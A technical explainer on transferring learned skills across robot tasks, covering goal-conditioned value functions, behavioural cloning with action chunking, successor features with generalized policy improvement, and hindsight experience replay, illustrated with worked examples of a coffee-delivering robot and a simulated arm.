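# Transferring learned skills and goals across robot tasks: successor features, hindsight relabelling and one-shot imitation

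## How a robot learns a task, and what it means to reuse what it learned

Transfer means doing better on one task because of what an agent learned on others. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, in a real or simulated body. Most learning robots learn one task at a time. Engineers train an arm to put a mug on a shelf, through many attempts or many human demonstrations, and get a controller for that one task. They may have to start again for a different shelf. Since the 1990s, researchers have therefore worked on agents that take a description of the task as an input, so that a person can redirect the robot with a list of numbers, a target position, a recording or a sentence.

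Transfer comes in degrees. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) separates an agent's performance on a new task before it has any data from that task, which the paper calls "jumpstart" or zero-shot transfer, from its performance after a fixed budget of further training. If a previously trained arm needs a hundred tries at the new shelf and an untrained arm needs ten thousand, the first arm has transferred something. But zero-shot transfer raises harder questions for whoever is in charge of the robot, because there is no training on the new task during which to catch a mistake.

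### Learning from reward

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the basic loop in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot arm and a mug are enough to illustrate it.

At each time step, the agent receives the state, which describes the situation, such as the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the mug. It then picks an action. For the simulated arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an action is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go next and one for the gap between its fingers. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. For example, the reward might be −1 after every move that leaves the mug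 off its target spot and 0 after a move that leaves it there. The rule that turns a state and an action into the next state is called the dynamics. The agent picks its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, if the arm starts with a good move and needs four moves in all, the sum is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0 = −2.71. If it starts by nudging the mug the wrong way and needs six, the sum is about −4.10. These sums are the action values, or Q-values, of the two opening moves. An action value is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy, which here is the best one. An agent with accurate action values doesn't need a plan, because it can choose the action with the highest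 value.

Action values obey the Bellman equation, which for the best policy reads

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over chance. In the example, the next state is three good moves from the target and has a value of −1.9, and −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9) does equal −2.71. The agent can use the equation to correct an estimate after a single step. It computes the right-hand side from what just happened and moves its old estimate towards the result.

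Two conventions in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* affect reuse. The first is that motors, linkages and sensors usually count as part of the environment, so giving an arm a longer forearm mathematically puts the agent in a different environment. The second is that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and lose the game. Such a reward leaves the method open, so if a glass stands between the mug and the target, an arm that receives −1 per step earns more reward by going straight through the glass than by going around it.

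### One stream of experience, many goals

Many systems learn faster by using each experience more than once. They keep a replay buffer of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe training as drawing random batches from this buffer and adjusting the network so that its action values come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation. The records come from older versions of the policy, often with random noise added so that the arm tries new actions.

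Learning about one policy from data that another policy produced is off-policy learning. It is possible because the Bellman equation needs to know what followed an action, and the reason for choosing the action is irrelevant. An arm that spent the morning fumbling towards the left shelf has therefore also collected facts about the right shelf. (Hindsight relabelling pushes this furthest, by treating a missed target as a success at the place where the object did end up.)

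To use those facts, the agent needs values for more than one goal. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of a single agent with many goals to Kaelbling in 1993, followed by Horde, a 2011 architecture that kept a separate value function for each goal and updated all of them from shared experience. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the collection with one network, Q(s, a, g), which takes the goal g as another input. To train it directly, they picked a recorded transition and a goal at random, calculated the reward the transition would have earned under that goal, and applied the Bellman correction. Similarly, a goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the desired outcome as an extra input.

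Schaul and colleagues' more elaborate training method suggests how such a network can estimate values for a goal absent from its training. They put known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and looked for short vectors, one per row and one per column, whose products reproduce the entries. They then trained one network to produce the row vector from a state and another to produce the column vector from a goal. Given a new goal, the second network computes a vector, and multiplying it by each state's vector gives an estimate of that state's value.

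The tests were small, mostly mazes on a grid. When the new goals were scattered among the training goals, the values were good enough for the agent to act on. A harder test put the training goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and the test goals in the fourth. In that room, the agent scored 24%, give or take 8, on a scale from 0 for random movement to 100 for the best possible behaviour. Schaul and colleagues also found that starting from the trained network reduced the number of samples needed to reach good performance on new goals to about 1,000, compared with 100,000 from scratch.

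### Learning by copying

Many robots learn without a reward. In behavioural cloning, a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot, and the policy learns through supervised learning to output the action the person took for each observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the basis of today's large general-purpose robot policies.

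The weakness of the method is drift. A small error takes the gripper somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the policy has no example to follow, and the next error is likely to be larger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound: a policy that errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's own states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound allows a mistake at every step, whereas independent errors would average one mistake in total.

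More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart around a floating track in a video game. Extra laps by the human expert did not change the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

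*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), however, proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert at will. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which depends on how much harm a single mistake does if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. An expert can quickly steer a kart back from the edge but can't undo the breaking of a mug, so in the second case querying the expert loses its advantage.

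The theoretical results are even worse for real arms because their movements are continuous. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changes to the learning procedure alone cannot rule out errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows like 2 to the power of the number of steps, but they find that it can grow closer to the square of the number of steps when the robot's commands are absolute positions.

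Results in practice have been much better, thanks in large part to action chunking, in which the policy predicts a run of actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before observing again. On Libero-10, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Lazzati and colleagues measured 19.8% success for policies that choose one action at a time and 88.7% for chunked ones. On the larger Libero-90, the rates were 68.9% and 89.2%. Part of their explanation is that chunked policies act on older observations, from when the robot had drifted less. A policy that chose one action at a time, but from a delayed observation, reached 94.0% on Libero-90. On a harder tool-hanging task, the delay alone reached 51.6%, against 75.2% for chunking, so it cannot explain the whole benefit. They attribute the rest to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several different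 moments.

They also found that on several tasks, the chunked and single-step policies had about the same error on held-out demonstrations but clearly different success rates. An engineer who checks only how well a network reproduces recorded human actions can therefore easily misjudge whether the arm will complete the task.

### What changes, and what has to stay the same

"A new task" can mean several different things. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, lists what can change for a simulated running robot: the positions it can occupy, the torques it can apply, the reward, the physics, the starting posture and the time allowed. For the arm and the mug, five kinds of change account for most cases.

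- **The reward.** The mug still has to reach the shelf, but jerky motion now costs something.
- **The goal.** The mug has to go somewhere else. This is a special case of a new reward, and Schaul and colleagues define a goal as something that alters the reward and leaves the dynamics alone.
- **The objects.** A taller mug looks different to the camera and may also slip differently in the gripper, so a new object often brings new dynamics with it.
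- **The dynamics.** The table is wet, or a motor has worn. *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control* (2023) isolates this case, with states, actions and reward all held constant.
- **The body.** *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a move from an arm with three links to one with four. The states and actions no longer even have the same number of dimensions, so the method relies on good behaviour looking alike in some shared description, such as the position of the arm's tip.

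Appearance can also be the only thing that changes. *DARLA* (2017) treats the move from a simulated Jaco arm to the real one as a change in the pixels, with the same actions and roughly the same physics and reward.

No method handles all of these at once. Successor features are running totals of chosen features that an agent expects to encounter. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* puts them in the class where states and dynamics stay the same and only the reward differs. The table lists what each family of methods assumes, though methods often still work when these assumptions are slightly violated.

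| Family of methods | How a person states the new task | What may change | What the method assumes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features | Reward weights | Reward, within the chosen features | Dynamics, objects, body |
| Goal-conditioned policies | Goal state | Goal | Dynamics, kind of object, body |
| One-shot imitation networks | One demonstration | Goal, arrangement of objects | Dynamics, body, general type of task |
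| Replay after alignment | One demonstration | Position of the object | Body, and a motion that still works after alignment |
| Behavioural foundation models | A task vector, computed from a reward, pose or motion | Reward, goal | Body, and roughly the dynamics |
| Language-steered robot models | A sentence | Goal, objects | A body like those in the training data |

The inputs also differ in how much they specify. Reward weights assign a value to each listed feature, for instance +1 for a placed mug and −0.1 for each unit of jerkiness, and to nothing else. A goal state can specify even less. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, it gave the desired position of one object, within a tolerance, but not the route. A demonstration includes the route but doesn't show which parts were deliberate. The demonstrator may have gone around the glass to avoid hitting it, or because her elbow was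 in the way. A sentence is the easiest input to produce and probably the hardest to interpret, because its effect depends on which actions accompanied similar words in training.

### Directing and predicting

Whoever is responsible for such a robot needs to know whether this input can change what the agent does in the way intended, and whether anyone can predict what the agent will do.

To *direct* an agent is to change its behaviour by giving it a different task, without retraining. To test this, researchers freeze the network, choose tasks from outside the training set, give the agent the input for each one and count successes by the new task's own criterion. They also need a control in which the agent gets the wrong input, because an arm that puts the mug on the left shelf nine times in ten, whichever shelf the input names, will still score well in trials where the left shelf is the target.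 Comparing the agent with one trained specially for the new task then shows how much performance is lost through reuse.

To *predict* an agent is to know, before it acts, what it will do and what side effects it will cause. To test this, the experimenter asks a person or a program to forecast whether the mug will arrive, how long it will take, and what else the arm will touch or break. The experimenter scores the forecasts over many runs, and they have to beat a baseline that always quotes the average success rate. The test should include events not mentioned in the task input, such as what happens to the glass. It should also include conditions unlike those of training, because an agent can stay competent there while pursuing a goal other than the intended one (goal misgeneralization).

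An agent can be predictable without being easy to direct. An arm that replays a single recorded motion regardless of its input is perfectly predictable but impossible to direct. Schaul and colleagues found a milder case of the reverse. They measured both how well their networks behaved and how accurately they predicted values. When they compressed the table of values into very short vectors, behaviour was already practically optimal at a length where the predictions were still improving. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values as long as the best action has the highest one. Even exact values would predict only part of what happens, since a value of −2.71 gives the mug's arrival time but no information about the glass.

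## Successor features on a navigation task and a simulated arm

An action value combines the rewards for the mug arriving and the glass breaking into one number, so their contributions cannot be separated. Successor features keep a separate expected future total for each kind of event, which lets a person change the reward for an event without making the agent relearn its values.

Successor features go back to Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993), which describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future under a fixed policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose a robot in a corridor with cells A, B and C moves right until it reaches C, where the episode ends. With γ = 0.9 and the current cell counted as 1, the representation of A is (1, 0.9, 0.81). If C holds a reward of 1 and the other cells hold nothing, A has a value of 0.81. If someone moves the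 reward to B, the value becomes 0.9, which the robot can calculate without walking down the corridor again. These numbers hold only for the policy of moving right, though, so a robot that waits in A before moving would need different ones.

### Separating the reward from the predictions

A list with one entry per state works for a corridor but not for an arm whose joints can take any angle. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with features, which are chosen measurements of a single step, such as whether a mug broke. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

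r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is the list of features, w is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of the first step, the second step and the steps after that. For a given policy π, the action value is then

Q(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w

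= ψ(s, a) · w

The second line follows because the weights stay the same throughout the task. The bracketed term in that line, ψ, contains the successor features. Each is the expected discounted sum of one feature when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Since ψ depends only on the policy and the environment, the task affects the action value only through w.

The successor features obey their own Bellman equation,

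ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ · ψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

which has the features where the usual equation has the reward. There is no maximum, because the next action is whatever π would do. Almost any method for learning action values will therefore also learn ψ, including off-policy methods. As for the weights, a person can supply them, or the agent can fit them to the rewards it observes, which is ordinary regression and much easier than learning a policy.

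Any reward can be written as a weighted sum of features, since the reward itself could be one of the features. But then ψ would just be the action value. The method is useful when a few features can express the rewards for many tasks that people want done.

### Coffee and broken mugs

Suppose a robot that delivers coffee in an office has two features, coffees delivered and mugs broken, and two policies, one fast and one careful. At the kitchen door, the successor features are (0.9, 0.3) for the fast policy and (0.6, 0.05) for the careful one. If the reward is 1 per delivery and −c per broken mug, the fast policy has a value of 0.9 − 0.3c and the careful one 0.6 − 0.05c.

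| Penalty per broken mug | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The careful policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds 1.2. If an office manager wants fewer breakages and raises the penalty from 1 to 2, the robot will switch to the careful policy immediately, without further training. The manager can also see in advance that the fast policy's breakage total is six times the careful policy's.

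That total is discounted, so it isn't quite a forecast of the number of broken mugs. With γ = 0.9, a mug that breaks ten steps later adds about 0.35 to it. Someone who wants the expected number of breakages over a whole trip would need to learn an undiscounted total too.

Harms that the features leave out are a bigger problem. Suppose the fast policy also scratches the floor on every trip. If another policy has the same totals for coffee and mugs but leaves the floor untouched, the two have equal values under every w, because φ · w doesn't depend on scratches. The manager may still reduce scratches by raising the mug penalty, if the hurried turns that break mugs also scratch the floor. But to penalise scratches directly, engineers have to add a feature for them and learn its total for every stored policy. They can do this from old records only if a sensor detected the scratches at the time.

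### Choosing among stored policies at every step

With more than one policy in the library, the robot does not have to settle on one of them for the whole trip. In generalized policy improvement (GPI), it computes the value of every available action under every stored policy, using the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

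where ψᵢ stands for the successor features of stored policy i. At a penalty of 2, the robot leaves the kitchen carefully, because 0.5 beats 0.3. Once it has passed the last shelf of mugs, there is hardly anything left to break, so the fast policy may now have the higher value, and the robot speeds up. The combination can do better than either policy alone. Barreto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Mehta and colleagues, which picked one policy at the outset.

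Their first theorem compares the combined policy, with value Q, with the stored ones:

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

The symbol ε is the largest error in any of the estimated values. If there are no errors, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state. This is because an action's score assumes that the robot will follow one stored policy afterwards. The robot actually chooses again at each step and switches only if the new policy scores at least as well, so the score never overstates how well the robot will do.

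With γ = 0.9, however, the deduction is 20ε, so an error of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed value by 1, which is more than the coffee delivery was worth. For a large neural network, nobody is likely to know ε, because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including ones the robot has never tried.

The second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new task, whose value is Q\*. It requires each stored policy to be optimal for some earlier task with weights wⱼ:

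Q\*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × ( φmax × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

The minimum is the distance between the new weights and those of the nearest solved task, and φmax is the maximum length of the feature vector. With γ = 0.9, φmax = 1, a distance of 0.1 and no error, the loss is at most 20 × 0.1 = 2.

Whether a loss bound of 2 is useful depends on the task. If the weights have length 1, the robot can earn at most 1 per step and 10 in total, so the loss is at most a fifth of the maximum. For a robot that delivers one coffee worth 1, the same bound is useless, and lowering it to 0.1 would require a solved task whose weights are within 0.005 of the new task's. The real loss can be far smaller than the bound. Raising the mug penalty from 0.5 to 1.1 moves the weights by 0.6, which gives a bound of 12, yet the fast policy is still the better of the two.

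Barreto and colleagues suggest covering the space of weights by solving enough tasks to have one near every set of weights engineers might want. But a plain grid with steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1 requires 441 policies for two weights and 9,261 for three.

Both theorems concern the total reward, not the individual features. At a penalty of 2, the careful policy guarantees the manager a value of at least 0.5. Combined policies with totals of (0.6, 0.05) and (0.9, 0.2) both meet this guarantee, but the second breaks four times as many mugs. The stored successor features describe the stored policies, and the combined policy generally differs from all of them, so predicting its breakages requires learning or measuring its totals separately.

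### Four rooms and an arm with two joints

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that moves through four rooms to a goal in the farthest one. The rooms held 12 objects in three classes, which the agent picked up by passing over them. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and the experimenters drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent went through 250 tasks. It had four features, one for each class of object and one for the goal. It was told when the task changed but had to estimate the new feature weights from the rewards.

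One comparison method was Q-learning, the standard algorithm for learning action values. It started from scratch on each task because keeping the old values made it perform worse. The other was probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent sometimes follows an old policy while it learns a new one, favouring old policies that have recently scored well. Policy reuse earned about twice the average return of Q-learning, and successor features with GPI earned more than twice that of policy reuse.

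To see how much of this was due to GPI, the experimenters repeated the runs without it, so the agent carried over only its latest successor features. It still started better than policy reuse, but eventually the two methods' totals grew at the same rate. The lasting advantage therefore seems to come from choosing among the stored policies, and the better start from separating rewards from predictions.

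The second test, which is closer to robotics, used a simulated arm with two joints that had to move its tip to a target. Its state was the angles and speeds of the joints, and each joint's motor could apply full torque in either direction or none, which makes nine possible actions. The reward was higher the closer the tip was to the target. The agent trained on four of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each. It quickly reached near-optimal performance on these four, and while it was learning one of them, its performance on all the others also improved, including the eight it never trained on.

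The last result shows transfer only to new weights over known features. The arm's features were its closeness to each of the 12 targets, including the eight test targets. Throughout training, the networks therefore learned to predict how close each stored policy would bring the arm to the test targets, before the agent had been asked to reach them. The experimenters then selected a test target by setting its weight to 1 and all other weights to 0. A thirteenth target would have had no feature of its own, and the agent could have aimed for it only if some weighted combination of the 12 features happened to describe it well.

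The second theorem's bound is also too loose to be useful in this experiment. Any two of these tasks are √2 apart, and φmax is at least 1, so with γ = 0.9 the bound allows a loss of at least 28. The rewards were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted return cannot exceed 10. The good results on the test targets are evidence that GPI works better than its guarantee, at least when all the targets are within reach of the same small arm.

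### Features learned from data

Barreto and colleagues knew which features determined the reward in both experiments. In the four rooms, they also tested an agent that had to learn its features. Q-learning collected data on the first 20 tasks, and a network with one shared layer learned from that data to predict all 20 rewards. The shared layer's outputs became the agent's features. This agent reached good performance faster than the one with the exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent more to learn from, whereas the exact features were zero except on top of an object or the goal.

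That was a favourable case, because the network's inputs included which objects the agent had picked up, and the exact features can be computed from those inputs. The experimenters also tried adding random noise to the features and adding objects that never carried a reward. Performance fell gradually in both cases.

What if the reward is not a weighted sum of the features at all? Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to any reward r in the same environment:

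loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × ( ‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

Here rᵢ is a reward that the features can express, ideally the one nearest to r, and rⱼ is the reward of a solved task. Each distance is the largest difference between two rewards on any single step. The new first term accounts for incomplete features. Suppose a scratch on the floor should reduce the reward by 0.5, and can occur on a step with no delivery and no breakage. Every expressible reward is then wrong by 0.5 on that step, and with γ = 0.9, the bound permits a loss of 10 from this term alone. The extension shows that small omissions have limited consequences, but the manager cannot use it to discover what has been omitted, because calculating the term requires already knowing about the scratches.

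The 2018 paper also reports that learning features and successor features together was unstable in practice. The learning targets for the successor features shift whenever the features change. The policies built on the successor features also determine which data the agent collects, and the features depend on that data. The paper instead chooses a few base tasks and uses their rewards as the features. With enough different base tasks, any reward that is a weighted sum of the original features can also be written as a weighted sum of the base rewards. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary action value for one stored policy on one base task, which the agent can learn from actual rewards without waiting for the features to settle.

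This has a benefit for prediction too. An entry in a learned feature vector may not correspond to anything a person could name, so an operator cannot look up how many mugs will break. An expected score on a known base task is at least interpretable. (Forward-backward representations, the method behind the humanoid BFM-Zero, give up hand-picked features altogether.)

The test environment was a three-dimensional room seen through the agent's own camera, with four types of object to collect or avoid. After training on the base tasks, the agent had good policies for new tasks almost immediately, since it only needed to estimate the weights. Agents that learned each new task by reinforcement learning sometimes matched or overtook it after many millions of steps. A version that started from the GPI policy and then kept learning beat the others on almost every task. In a further test, the base tasks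 could express only rewards in which two of the object types had the same value. On tasks where their values differed, performance sometimes dropped, but generally not by much.

### Which policies to store

Features that can express every task's reward do not guarantee a useful library of policies. In an example from the 2018 paper by Barreto and colleagues, all the base tasks penalise collecting objects and none rewards it. A weighted sum of their rewards can still express every task in the room, because weights can be negative. But the best policy for each base task is to stand still, so the library contains no behaviour that GPI can use when a new task rewards collecting an object.

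In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) ask which policies are enough for every possible set of weights. They train one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on all the others, so that each policy collects one thing and avoids the rest. They prove that GPI over these policies obtains the highest possible total reward on any weighted sum of the features.

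The proof needs strong assumptions. Each feature must be either zero or a fixed positive amount, and the agent must be able to obtain it without triggering any other. The environment must also be deterministic. Randomness would generally make it impossible to guarantee that only one feature is triggered, since a robot that might slip cannot be sure of avoiding the others. The total is also undiscounted, so a policy is not penalised for taking longer.

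Alver and Precup ran their experiments on a 10 by 10 grid with two types of item. A library of two policies, each collecting one type and avoiding the other, did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding up to three more policies did not help. The usual library in earlier work, whose policies collect one type and ignore the other, failed on tasks where one type was good and the other bad. That failure is slightly at odds with the 2018 experiment, where an agent trained only on positive rewards did well on tasks with negative ones. The two results are probably compatible, because the 2018 agent was compared with agents that had to learn the new task, whereas Alver and Precup compared two libraries.

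Their recipe, applied literally to the coffee robot, requires one policy that delivers coffee without breaking mugs and another that breaks mugs without delivering coffee. The second is needed only because the theorem covers every set of weights, including those that reward breakage, so an office could leave it out.

They also tried tasks that no fixed set of weights can describe, such as collecting all items of one type before the other. For these, a second learner chose new weights at each step and passed them to GPI. With the library of independent policies, this learner learned faster than with the usual library and eventually performed as well as an agent trained directly on the task.

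Alver and Precup take the second theorem to imply that behaving optimally on every task, speed included, would require a policy for every set of weights, of which there are infinitely many. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show that a finite library is enough, because many sets of weights share the same best policy. They treat each feature as a separate objective, which makes the problem identical to one already studied in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The solution to that problem is a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every choice of weights.

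The coffee robot shows which policies belong in such a set. If it also had a middling policy with totals of (0.7, 0.2), that policy would never be worth storing, because the fast policy beats it when the penalty is below 1.2 and the careful policy beats it when the penalty is above 1.2. A policy with totals of (0.8, 0.15) would be worth storing, since at a penalty of 1.2 its value is 0.62, compared with 0.54 for both the fast and careful policies.

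Alegre and colleagues built the set by adapting an existing algorithm, optimistic linear support, which repeatedly selects weights, trains a policy for them and adds that policy's successor features to the library. They prove that GPI over the complete set gives an optimal policy for any new weights without more data, and they bound the loss when the set is incomplete. This guarantee is much better than the one based on distance. It still depends on solving each selected task properly, which is the hard part on a real robot. It also depends on having the right features, since a policy that is optimal for features describing only coffee and mugs may still scratch the floor.

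### When the dynamics change

Everything so far assumes that actions keep having the same effects. Successor features summarise what happens when a policy runs in a particular environment, so they go out of date when the environment changes. Suppose the office floor gets wet and the fast policy's breakage total rises to 0.8, while the stored total stays at 0.3. At a penalty of 1, the robot predicts a value of 0.6 for the fast policy, but the actual value is 0.1. Changing the weights does not correct the prediction. In the theorems, this error is part of ε, which the manager cannot see.

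Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, address this by giving the dynamics their own weights. They write the probability of each next state as a weighted sum of fixed transition patterns, with weights p. A dry floor and a wet floor could be two such patterns, with a damp floor somewhere in between. In place of the list ψ, the agent learns a table τ with a row for each transition pattern and a column for each reward feature, and computes the action value as

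Q = p · τ · w

A person can now specify the floor as well as the task. But the agent learned each table for a particular policy and particular reference dynamics. When someone asks about a different floor, the formula applies the new dynamics only to the first step and assumes the old dynamics after that.

The extended version of the second theorem accounts for changed dynamics through a mismatch κ, which measures how far the probabilities of the next state can differ between the new dynamics and the reference dynamics. If κ is zero, the original bound holds. Otherwise, the bound has additional terms, one of which grows with 1/(1 − γ)³. For example, if γ = 0.9, φmax = 1, there is no learning error, and a stored task has the same reward weights, with length 1, then a κ of 0.01 for the whole library allows a loss of 20. This is the entire range between the best conceivable total, 10, and the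 worst, −10, yet a κ of 0.01 can mean that only half of one per cent of the probability has moved from one outcome to another. Having one stored policy from a similar floor is also not enough, because any policy in the library can determine the next action, and a badly outdated one may have a high predicted value.

As with the arm, the results were better than the bound would suggest, though the experiments were tiny. The agent moved on a three-by-four grid with one good exit, one bad exit and a penalty for each step, and it sometimes slipped sideways. Nikulski and colleagues trained it on four combinations of step penalty and slipperiness, then tested it on 620, including those four. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average. The main comparison was a 2019 method that uses one network to predict the successor features of many policies but has no input for the dynamics. It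 averaged 86.7% after training on the same four combinations.

They also trained a version of their method in which only the slipperiness varied. The values it predicted for actions had the largest average error, at 0.263 compared with 0.063 for the full method, but it chose the optimal action 91.3% of the time, the second-best result. The compressed networks of Schaul and colleagues were also much better at choosing actions than at predicting their values.

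In all these tests, the agent received the true weights for the reward and the dynamics, and its features were given in advance. Nikulski and colleagues leave learning the features to future work and acknowledge that a weighted sum of transition patterns may not describe complex environments with continuous states or actions, such as robotic control.

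## Hindsight experience replay on a robot arm

To use successor features, engineers have to decide in advance which features matter. Specifying the result they want, such as a box at a certain spot on the table, is often easier. The reward is then −1 for each step with the box off its target and 0 otherwise. But an untrained arm almost never gets the box to the right spot. Nearly all its recorded steps therefore have a reward of −1, which provides almost no basis for choosing one action over another.

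Engineers usually respond by shaping the reward, adding terms for partial progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention a 2017 system that learned to stack one brick on another using a reward with five fairly complicated terms, which engineers had to balance. Their own method, hindsight experience replay, keeps the simple reward and changes the goals in the records of past attempts. If the arm pushes the box 10 cm too far to the left, the attempt has missed the target but still shows how to move the box to where it stopped.

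### The algorithm

Training repeats five steps.

1. Pick a goal and a starting position, and run the current policy with that goal as an input and some random noise in its actions.
2. Store every transition in the replay buffer with the original goal and the reward it earned.
3. For each transition, pick a few other goals from the states the arm reached in the same attempt.
4. Recompute the reward under each of these goals and store another copy of the transition with the new goal and reward.
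5. Train the networks on random batches from the buffer, using any off-policy method.

Engineers have to supply a formula that gives the reward for any goal and a rule that maps each state to a goal the state satisfies. For the box, the rule just returns the box's position.

Replacing the goal is valid for the same reason that off-policy learning works. The goal affects which action the arm chooses but not the physics, so the recorded state, action and next state are still correct and only the reward has to change.

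### A bit-flipping episode by hand

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested the idea on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 until the row matches a target. An episode lasts n steps. Suppose the row starts at 000, the target is 111, and an untrained agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again.

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 010 |
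|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | second | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | first | 010 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, all three flips earn −1. With the final state, 010, as the goal, the third flip earns 0 and the other two still earn −1. If the episode ends on success and γ is 0.9, the Bellman equation gives the second flip a value of −1 and the first a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

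The first flip was a mistake, since flipping the second bit would have produced 010 immediately. Relabelling doesn't teach the agent to repeat that mistake. The value of −1.9 is correct for the first flip, and the agent will stop choosing it once it learns from another episode that flipping the second bit is worth 0.

The agent can also relabel the first step with the goal 100 and the second with 110, and each step then earns a reward of 0. In each of these successes, the agent flipped a bit that differed from the goal. If the network learns to flip such bits, the agent can also reach 111, even if it has never seen that state.

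A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible rows. With relabelling, it easily solved 50 bits, which allow about 10¹⁵ rows. A reward based on the distance to the target also solves this toy problem, so the arm was the harder test for relabelling.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues simulated a Fetch robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had to move a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked to prevent grasping. In the sliding task, it had to hit a puck so that the puck stopped at a target beyond its reach. In pick-and-place, it had to lift the box to a point in the air. Half of the training episodes for this last task began with the box already in the gripper, because they could not get the training to work otherwise. They later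 found that training works without this help if some targets are on the table.

An attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of the target, or the puck within 20 cm. The robot learned through deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), in which one network picks the action and another estimates its value. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states helped somewhat, but only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly. Training took about two and a half hours on eight processor cores, or six hours for sliding.

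An arm that ignored its goal could not have scored this well. The pushing targets came from a square with 30 cm sides, so a box that always stopped in the middle would be within 7 cm of the target in only about 17% of trials. For sliding, the figure is about 35%. A person can therefore direct the arm by changing the goal, at least within the region used in training.

Relabelling helped even when every episode had the same target. But the arm learned faster when the targets varied, so an engineer who needs the box in only one place should still train the arm on many targets.

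The choice of substitute goals matters too. The simplest strategy, "final", uses the last state of the episode. "Future" uses k random states that the arm reached after the replayed transition in the same episode, "episode" uses k random states from anywhere in that episode, and "random" uses k random states from all of training so far. Every strategy except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, but only "future" solved sliding almost perfectly. This makes sense because an action can only affect what happens after it.

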